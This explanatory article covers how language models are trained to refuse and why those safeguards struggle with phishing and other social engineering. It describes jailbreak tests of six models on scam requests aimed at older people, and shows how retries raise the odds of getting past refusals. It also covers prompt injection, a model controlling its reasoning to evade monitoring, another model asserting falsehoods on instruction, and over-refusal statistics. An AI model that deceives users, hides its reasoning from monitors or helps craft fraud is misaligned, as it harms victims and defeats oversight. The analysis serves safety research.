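# Safety techniques for generative language models and the social-engineering risk they leave

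## How language models are made safe, and what social engineering is

A generative language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to draft letters, summarise documents and write code, and increasingly let them take actions such as reading and answering email. Their fluency is also useful for social engineering, which means getting a person to give up money, access or information by deceiving or pressuring them. Social engineering works mostly through language, such as an email, a telephone script or a friendship carried on by text message. Developers try to keep their models from contributing to it with largely the same safety techniques they use against hate speech or instructions for weapons. It is uncertain how well those techniques work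 against social engineering, because a fraudulent message often reads like ordinary friendly or business writing.

### From raw text to a working assistant

The International AI Safety Report (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones. Developers can add safeguards during most stages.

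Making a language model safe begins with its training data. Developers collect text from across the internet, clean it and remove duplicates, and they can also remove material they do not want the model to learn. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to do this: matching keywords, running a detector that scores each passage, or dropping everything by authors known for harmful posts. However, a model that has seen little hate speech may be worse at recognising it. For this reason, Meta decided not to filter the training data for its Llama 2 model thoroughly.

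In pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, whether that is a recipe or a fraudulent letter.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show the model good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training rewards the kind they rated highly. Refusal training, also part of this stage, teaches the model to decline requests that the developer's policy forbids. What the model learns from human feedback depends on the ratings, and Bengio,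 Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the first International AI Safety Report, that human raters can be inconsistent or share a systematic error.

GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The company offering such a product usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, such as to discuss only a bank's own accounts. Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. Li and Fung's *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes a scheme in which the system prompt takes priority over the user, and the user over web pages and other outside text. Developers can also add filters to the product, which are separate classifiers that check what a user sends or what the model writes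 and can block it.

After release, the developer can monitor accounts for signs of abuse, such as high volume or a pattern across many conversations. This works only when the developer, or a company it supplies, runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine, where the original developer can't see how it is used. They can also retrain the model or run it without filters.

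Each of these safeguards sometimes fails, so developers stack them, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. Bengio and colleagues compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. If a threat passes through a hole in one slice, the next should block it. This assumes that the safeguards have different weaknesses. Refusal training and an output filter may well both miss a phishing email in plain business prose, because both rely on the text, which looks harmless. Account monitoring uses different evidence, so it may add more protection here than a second filter would.

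### How surveys sort the safeguards, and where fraud fits

A still useful scheme from Deng and colleagues (2023) sorts the methods into four phases: pretraining, alignment, inference and post-processing. Methods in pretraining and alignment change the model's parameters. At inference, the parameters stay fixed and the developer steers the output as the model writes, for example by setting the probability of certain words to zero or by adding a system prompt. Post-processing happens after the model finishes a draft and before the user sees it. A detector may reject the draft, the system may choose the safest of several drafts, or an editing program may replace a few offending words. The scheme does not include account monitoring.

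Later surveys were broader. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) groups problems by component: data, model, prompt, alignment and scale. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 900 papers covering the whole life cycle, from preparing data to commercial use. *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) arranges its papers by type of model and attack. Li and Fung split defences into prevention, which changes the model or its input, and detection, which flags bad inputs or outputs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) makes the most useful addition for social engineering, a list of seven kinds of attacker by what each can reach. It matches a user who can only send prompts with four defences: refusal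 training, rate limits, output filtering and abuse monitoring.

Most of this literature gives fraud little space. Deng and colleagues devote one paragraph to malicious use, covering information warfare and badly supervised agents, and the six classifiers they tabulate detect toxicity, offensive language, sensitive topics or unsafe dialogue. Wang and colleagues' chapter on applications has headings for truthfulness, privacy, robustness, copyright, ethics and governance. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 372 studies of harmful content and sorts the harm into toxic, harassing, offensive and biased text. Its search terms included profanity, racism, cyberbullying and radicalisation, but no word for fraud, scams or phishing, so the search was unlikely to find papers on those subjects.

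Among the general surveys, only Li and Fung treat phishing and other social engineering as a separate category of misuse. They describe an experiment in which GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard all produced working phishing emails, often without elaborate tricks to get past their training. Those models are now several generations old. Phishing also has a specialist survey, *SoK* (2025), and the International AI Safety Report devotes a section to manipulation. The thin coverage in the other general surveys suggests caution with general safety scores, though it doesn't show that safeguards fail against fraud. A model that does well on tests of abusive language may or may not do well when asked for a convincing fake invoice.

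### Social engineering and its main forms

Security researchers used the term "social engineering" long before language models existed. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents and security, defines it as the use of deception and manipulation to trick people into disclosing sensitive information or to gain unauthorised access to systems. The survey cites Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which ranked social engineering as the second most common attack pattern, at 17%, and an IBM estimate that the average such breach costs $4.77 million. Both figures cover breaches of organisations, so they leave out most of what individuals lose to scams.

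Phishing is the best-known form of social engineering. The attacker imitates someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank or an employer, and sends many people much the same message, hoping that some will hand over a password, click a link or transfer money. Spear phishing targets one recipient and uses details about that person's job, colleagues or habits. The research and writing used to take the attacker an hour or more per victim, but a language model can now do this work.

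In pretexting, the attacker invents a role and a situation that make the request seem routine, such as an auditor who needs a file or a technician who needs a login. In romance-baiting, the swindler builds emotional trust over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Almost any message from those weeks, taken alone, could come from a sincere admirer. Attackers also combine these forms, since a spear-phishing email normally uses a pretext.

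### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. It includes a doctor laying out the evidence for a vaccine and a caller frightening a pensioner into emptying an account. The International AI Safety Report distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the method used. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that the person comes to endorse the new belief as their own. Manipulation influences someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

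Researchers dispute where persuasion becomes manipulation. A salesman might invent no facts but keep a tired customer in the shop until she signs. She may know what he is doing, so if manipulation has to go unnoticed, he has perhaps not manipulated her. He has if manipulation is defined as persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, because exhaustion weakens it. The second definition suits social engineering better, because fraud relies heavily on urgency and fear, which can work even when the victim notices the pressure.

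Deception is one form of manipulation, in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. The victim may then reason soundly from that belief, as when an employee pays an invoice because she wrongly believes the email requesting it came from her manager. A deceiver can also mislead by selecting only certain true statements.

### Tool, manipulator, victim

Language models enter the picture in three different positions, and the safeguards that matter change with the position.

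A person may use a language model to deceive others. The user is then the adversary, and the victim usually never interacts with the model and has no say in its settings. Refusal training, filters and account monitoring are meant to stop this user, who can still reword the request, split it into harmless-looking pieces or switch to another model.

The model itself may also manipulate the person it is talking to. An operator may want this, but it can also happen without anyone intending it. The International AI Safety Report cites several studies in which products built to hold users' attention, including some AI companions, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. None of the seven attackers in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's table fits this case, because all are people or organisations acting on a system from outside or inside. A filter for forbidden requests is of little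 use when the user has not made one.

Finally, a third party may deceive an AI assistant that is working for someone else, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. Li and Fung describe an experimental worm that spread this way from one AI email assistant to another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend a different set of defences against prompt injection, including labels that record where a text came from and strict limits on what the assistant may do. Prompt injection closely resembles ordinary fraud, since in both cases the recipient acts on a message because of a mistake about its source or purpose.

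### Why fraud is unlike weapon instructions

Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who asks for them or what reason they give, so a developer can aim to have the model withhold them altogether. Most fraudulent messages, however, contain no dangerous information. An overdue-payment reminder from a criminal posing as a supplier can be word for word the same as one the real supplier would send. The harm comes from a false sender or a false purpose, and neither has to appear in the text that the model writes.

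This weakens some safeguards more than others. Bengio and colleagues report emerging evidence that removing material from training data works better against complex harmful abilities, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. They do not discuss fraud in that passage, but writing a phishing email is surely closer to the simple end. A model learns to do it from the same letters and notices it learns to write any business email from, and no developer could remove those. A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to infer the purpose from the wording of the request, and a filter on outputs has only a polite letter to check.

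The contrast has limits, because some fraudsters state their aim openly, a copy of a real bank's login page is more suspicious than a payment reminder, and questions about dangerous chemistry often come from students. Dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, therefore occur in both fields, but in fraud they are close to the norm. One response is safe completion, which trains a model to help as far as policy allows instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal.

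### Two basic measures

Researchers judge a safeguard by two kinds of error. The model can fulfil a forbidden request, or it can refuse a harmless one, which is called a false refusal. The compliance rate is the share of forbidden requests that the model fulfils; papers often call it the attack success rate.

Suppose that 10,000 people ask a model to write a payment reminder, and that 100 of them are fraudsters. The model writes the letter for 15 of the fraudsters and refuses 396 of the 9,900 honest users, so its compliance rate is 15% and its false refusal rate is 4%. Honest users make up more than four in five of the 481 people refused, even though both rates look respectable. Neither rate means much without the other, because a developer could reduce the compliance rate to zero by refusing everybody.

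Compliance also depends on how many tries the user gets. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real attempts are not independent, but more tries still raise the chance of success. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers given ten tries got past the safeguards of major models released up to mid-2025 about half the time. If tries were independent, a 7% chance of success on each would produce that result. The compliance rate measures only whether the model writes the text. Researchers separately study whether people fall for it by measuring how many recipients click.

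## Training models to refuse

A base model does not tend to refuse requests, so developers have to train it to do so. They start with a written policy and, over several steps, make the model more likely to refuse some requests and less likely to refuse others.

### From a written policy to example refusals

The developer first writes down what the model should and should not help with. Rules about fraud are hard to write. A ban on phishing emails would also stop a security team that wants a realistic exercise for its own staff, and a ban on deceptive messages would cover a false invitation that lures someone to their own surprise party. A workable policy therefore has to describe circumstances as well as content, although the model often cannot check the circumstances.

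Staff, contractors or other models then write examples that pair forbidden requests with good refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples. The training algorithm calculates the probability the model assigns to each piece of the target answer and adjusts the parameters to raise it. The model is trained to produce the answer, with the request serving only as context. On standard tests, this usually blocks more than 95% of unsafe prompts, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

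### Preference pairs and the reward model

An example refusal shows the model one acceptable answer but not how much worse the alternatives would have been. That comparison is often the most important thing to teach for borderline requests, so developers collect preference pairs. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The rater should prefer a refusal to a finished email if the prompt asks for a fake bank alert, but should prefer the finished letter if it asks for a genuine payment reminder.

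People cannot rate every answer a model might write, so the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score, r(x, y). Most developers assume that the gap between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other, an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

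Here y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the raters' choices.

A rater reading a polite letter about an overdue invoice cannot tell whether the debt exists, so the reward model will probably learn to score such letters highly.

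### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

In the next step the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If this runs unchecked, the language model starts producing answers that exploit errors in the reward model, such as long apologies that happen to score well. Developers limit the problem by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They look for the model π that maximises

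E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x.
- π₀ is a fixed copy of the model as it was before this step.
- E[…] is an average over prompts x from the training set and the answers y that π writes to them.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of drift. For each prompt it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the answers that π gives, and the objective averages this over the prompts. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as π comes to favour answers that π₀ would rarely have given.
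- β is a positive number that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀.

Suppose a model can respond to a phishing request only by writing the email or by refusing, and the starting model refuses 10% of the time. A refusal gets a reward of 1 and the email gets 0. The optimal policy π multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 45%. With β = 0.2, it rises to 94%. No positive β brings it to 100%, because the email always keeps some probability. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but the example shows that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely without removing the model's ability to give them.

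The formula also has no term for the person typing. The probability of a refusal depends on x, the text the model receives, so a bookkeeper and a scammer who send the same text are equally likely to be refused.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because it needs a reward model and a constant supply of new answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University published direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither because it trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

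The derivation starts from the solution in the example above, where the best π multiplies π₀ by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the last term is the same for both and cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

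L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

E now averages over stored examples, each containing a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and the other symbols keep their meanings. The first ratio is how many times more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second is the same for the rejected answer. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, if training doubles the probability of a preferred refusal and halves that of the rejected phishing email, the loss falls to about 0.63.

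DPO is simpler to run, but its loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. The loss can fall even while the preferred refusal becomes less likely, as long as the rejected email loses probability faster. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which raters may never have seen. DPO also learns from a fixed collection of pairs, so if few of them involve fraud, the model's behaviour on fraud depends on whatever carries over from other subjects.

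### Reasoning over the policy before answering

All of these methods train the model on examples and ratings, so it has to infer the policy's rules from individual cases. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches the model the text of the policy. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

The method has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant part of the policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and the developers discard the poor ones. They then delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining examples. The reasoning in these examples refers to rules that are not in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall them. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which a judge model uses the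 policy to score answers. OpenAI did not show this judge the reasoning, because rewarding reasoning for looking good might teach a model to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it then did.

Training a model to recall the safety policy should help with fraud, where whether a request is allowed depends on the circumstances. Suppose a policy permits sample phishing emails for staff training but forbids emails ready to send to a named target. A model trained only on example refusals may decline both requests because both mention phishing. A model that recalls the policy can work out which rule applies. However, it can reason only about the information in the conversation. If the user lies convincingly about the purpose, the model may apply the policy correctly and still help a criminal.

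OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, says that reasoning makes models more helpful and better at resisting attempts to get round the rules. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it may not apply to ordinary use. Still, a chain of thought that cites the right rule is weak evidence that the rule decided the answer.

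### A test with phishing requests

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, published in November 2025, Heiding and Lermen tested whether six models would refuse requests for scam messages aimed at older people. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

The study used 40 prompts of four kinds. Ten were open requests for a phishing email, ten were the same request with a professional justification, ten were requests for a suitable message with no mention of a crime, and ten included a claim that the model's safety rules did not apply. People wrote the first prompts, and a Grok model produced variations on them. Each of the six models received every prompt once, for a total of 240 interactions.

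Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the responses. It counted any response containing a phishing message as compliance, even if the message came with a warning that it was for education only. Responses counted as refusals if the model declined, discussed protection against phishing instead, or offered only vague theory. This method is better than searching for stock apologies, since a model can apologise and then write the email. But Heiding and Lermen do not describe checking the grades against human judgement, and the grader belongs to the same family as one of the models it graded.

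GPT-5 and Claude complied least. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of requests of one or more kinds, and some almost never refused certain kinds. All six companies train their models to refuse some requests, so these large differences probably reflect how much effort each company put into this subject and which requests it wanted its model to refuse, though the test cannot separate the two.

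The individual figures are much less certain than the overall pattern. Each rate for one model and one kind of request is based on ten prompts. If a model complies with seven of ten, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89%. If it complies with none, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. These intervals assume the ten prompts are unrelated, and variations on the same few originals provide less information. The 70% threshold also applies to each model's worst result out of four, and the worst of several noisy results tends to look worse than it is. With 100 unrelated prompts of each kind, the interval around 70% would shrink to roughly 60% to 78%.

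Compliance with the requests that mention no crime is also hard to interpret. A plea for money from a relative could come from a real relative, so a model that helps to write one has not clearly failed. Heiding and Lermen's printed example of a request that declares the safety rules void has the same problem, since it asks for an ordinary-looking message about health insurance. A high compliance rate there might mean that the false claim about the rules worked, or that the model would have written the message anyway. Compliance with the open requests for phishing is the clearest evidence of failure, because those requests have no innocent reading.

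The test used English prompts on a single date. It was run through the companies' programming interfaces, so the results may not match what users of the chat products would have seen. Models with low rates could still be used to write phishing emails. When the same researchers tested phishing emails on older volunteers, some of the emails came from Claude and GPT models.

### What retries do to a refusal rate

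Heiding and Lermen call even a 70% compliance rate an inadequate safeguard, because a user can run a prompt again or change it slightly. Retries matter at far lower rates too. As in the earlier example with ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 10% compliance, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Seven attempts are enough to make success more likely than not.

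| Compliance rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Independence is only an approximation, and the true chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If one prompt in ten always works and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 10%, but someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it 20 times also has only a 10% chance of success, far below 88%. Real prompts probably fall between this extreme and full independence, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. A user who adjusts the request after each refusal, or moves to a more compliant model, may do better than the formula predicts.

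OpenAI now includes repeated attempts in some of its tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports results against attackers who can respond to the model's answers over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks. This is a much better measure of the risk from a determined fraudster than a single-attempt rate. Developers can also make later attempts harder than the first. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more readily, and over a broader range of dual-use requests, when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

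How much refusals hinder a criminal depends on the fraud. Someone who wants one text for a mass mailing needs a single success and can send the result to thousands of people. A romance-baiting operation needs usable replies from the model for weeks, so refusals will interrupt it more often, although the criminal may only have to try again each time.

### False refusals

If a model refused more readily, retries would succeed less often, but some models already refuse many harmless requests, partly because of how developers build the training data.

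Refusals tend to sound alike. Liu and colleagues found that the answers in three public safety datasets were more repetitive than those in ordinary training data. In WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of the three, 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in the ordinary data. A model trained to give the same few replies to many different requests can learn to refuse whenever a request contains an alarming word. For example, a small Llama model refused to answer when the researchers asked how to "smash" an exam.

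They then fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on different mixtures of data. With no safety examples in the mixture, it refused 63% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of questions that merely sound dangerous. The rate rose to 84% with 40% safety examples and 97% with 100%, though it dipped between 50% and 70% safety examples. We can't infer the rates of commercial models from these figures, because those models are far larger, and a rate of 63% without any safety examples is itself strange. The upward trend is more informative, and suggests that adding more refusals of the same sort is a poor way to make a model careful. Liu and colleagues instead added a term to the training loss that affects the model's internal activity. This reduced false refusals by 35 percentage points, while the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts.

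That result shows that reducing one kind of error does not always increase the other. If a model refuses because a request contains a particular word, better training can teach it to ignore that word. The trade-off remains when honest and fraudulent requests really do look alike.

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses those above some threshold. Scores for honest requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a subject where harmful requests stand out, their scores follow the same curve around a mean of 4. If the model refuses 5% of honest requests, it lets through about 1% of harmful ones. If it refuses only 1% of honest requests, it lets through about 5% of harmful ones. Now suppose that scores for fraud requests have a mean of 1, so the two curves largely overlap. The model then lets through 74% of the fraud requests if it refuses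 5% of honest ones, and 91% if it refuses 1%.

These numbers are invented, but developers face this tradeoff whenever they respond to complaints about an overcautious model. Where the curves overlap, refusing fewer honest users also means refusing fewer fraudsters. Developers can avoid this only by moving the curves apart, which takes better information about the request, or by giving the model options other than answering or refusing, as safe completion does.

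### What developers report about newer models

All six models that Heiding and Lermen tested now have successors. The leading ones are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and compliance rates from 2025 do not necessarily apply to them.

The most relevant developer statement is OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when asked to help commit fraud in an agentic setting, where a model can take actions as well as write. The tests judge both those actions and the final reply, which matters because a model could send a fraudulent email and then write a cautious reply. The statement does not include either model's compliance rate.

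OpenAI built these tests from difficult real conversations, including cases that earlier models had handled badly, and ran its safety benchmarks without the filters that surround the finished product. The error rates are therefore higher than ordinary users would produce. The company also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones, which would mean that OpenAI has moved the bell curves apart. But this result combines many kinds of harm, so it could improve even if fraud, where the curves overlap heavily, barely changed.

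The firmest numbers concern subjects other than social engineering. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusal training, covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the retry formula, an 8.5% failure rate would still give an 83% chance of at least one successful jailbreak in 20 independent attempts, which is why OpenAI backs up the trained refusals with classifiers and account monitoring.

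Refusal behaviour can also get worse from one version to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the GPT-6.2 system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that it adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after resistance to jailbreaks had declined. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, describes one such lapse in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological filters switched off, and this variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.

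The episode shows how quickly a developer can restore refusals once somebody measures them. Fraud may get less of this attention. The capabilities that OpenAI formally tracks in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same underlying model, separated by safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Both companies may well train their models hard against scams too, but specialist testers would be less likely to catch a lapse in fraud refusals before release.

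In its system card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discloses a weakness that comes close to fraud. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often went along with system prompts that asked it, in some circumstances, to assert claims it knew to be false. The customer normally doesn't see the system prompt, so if the company that wrote it is dishonest, the model has to refuse a deception that its instructions describe as part of its job.

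## Requests whose purpose the model cannot see

A model can read the deception in a dishonest system prompt, but it may find none in a request for an account-verification notice, because a bank employee and an impostor can ask for one in the same words. A stranded traveller and a swindler posing as somebody's grandson can also make identical requests for help with a message asking the family for money. The two bell curves from the earlier example then coincide, and no threshold separates honest users from fraudsters.

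A developer who can only choose between yes and no has to pick one answer for everybody who sends that text. Suppose a fraction q of them are fraudsters, helping a fraudster does harm H on average, and helping an honest user brings a benefit B. Refusing them all is better only if

qH > (1 − q)B

If 1% of the people making a request are fraudsters, refusing is the better choice only if the harm per fraudster (H) is more than 99 times the benefit per honest person (B). A fake bank notice mailed to thousands of people might well do that much harm, but H counts only the harm that the model's help adds, and a criminal who is refused can copy a real notice instead. The model has to either turn away 99 honest people for each fraudster it stops or help all 100.

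Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. They point out that a phishing email is a regular email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that this claim is too sweeping and that some safeguards do belong in the model. The evidence on fraud partly supports both sides. Heiding and Lermen found large differences in how often models complied with scam requests, including openly fraudulent ones, so training probably does help when the purpose is visible, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right about requests where it is not.

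Refusal training adds another problem because it teaches a model to guess a request's purpose from its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. Two prompts asked for the same technical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely, which a fireworks crew or a bomber could use. The model answered one in full and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously.

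### Judging the answer instead of the user

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed safe completion as an alternative in August 2025. It bases the safety decision on the content of the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5. By October, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, listed both refusal and safe completion as responses to harmful instructions.

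The method builds on deliberative alignment, so the model first learns to recall the policy and reason about it. The examples used for fine-tuning teach it to choose among three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** the model helps fully, because the request is harmless.
- **Safe completion:** the model gives general guidance without operational detail, because the policy restricts the subject but does not forbid it.
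- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives, because it cannot safely meet even part of the request.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one prohibits answers that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, such as step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or the disclosure of sensitive data. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work. If the user announces an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even information the policy would otherwise allow.

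Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a reward:

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score between 0 and 1. An answer that fully follows the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline answer gets something in between. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can score well directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The reward models that produce these scores take only the prompt and the final answer as input.

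The reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, so a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. If the scores were added, high helpfulness could make up for the lack of safety. A curt refusal gets little reward because its helpfulness score is low.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for an email telling a bank's customers to verify their accounts. The model could write the email as asked, refuse, or write a safer draft that contains no link and asks customers to open the bank's own app. The safer draft serves an honest bank almost as well, but it is useless to an impostor because it sends customers to the real bank.

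| Answer | h | s | r = h × s | r if the grader misses the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Safer reframed draft | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When the grader gives full compliance a safety score of 0.3, the safer draft scores highest by a wide margin. The flat refusal scores lowest, below the fully compliant email that the grader rates as mostly unsafe. With these numbers, full compliance beats refusal whenever its safety score exceeds 0.2, so a model that cannot produce a good alternative may learn to write the risky email.

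The safer draft receives a higher reward only if the grader detects a problem with the original email. A well-written verification notice looks like the ones that real banks send. If the grader therefore raises the safety score to 0.95, full compliance receives a reward of 0.95, which is more than the safer draft receives. The fraudster's draft receives the higher reward whenever its safety score is above 0.7.

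The safety score can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give each of the three answers, and the drift penalty β is 0.1. By the formula from the earlier refusal example, the trained model writes the safer draft 98% of the time if full compliance has a safety score of 0.3, and the full email 92% of the time if that score is 0.95.

In biology, more detailed answers are usually more dangerous, so a grader can detect the danger by reading them. But a grader cannot tell from a verification email who will send it, and filters miss friendly scam messages for the same reason.

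### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions differed only in their safety training, which taught one to refuse and the other to use safe completion. Each version answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, four times per prompt. About two thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour, the category where fraud would normally fall. The rest involved sexual content, hate or sensitive information.

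A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. It also marked every answer as safe or unsafe under the policy, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

Safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. A model can gain a point or two on malicious prompts while still declining them, because the helpfulness scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a reply with safety advice and 3 to one with suitable alternatives.

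On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, because the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were generally rated less severe than the refusal model's. This is less reassuring for social engineering, because a grader that judges severity from the text may rate a convincing phishing email as minor.

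Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grades. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared the two models' answers without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

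The difference was larger between the released models. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. The two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so safe completion may explain only part of the gap. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Leaving out detail makes answers about biological risk safer, but it often doesn't make answers about fraud safer, and Yuan and colleagues give no separate results for fraud.

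### Matched requests with different purposes

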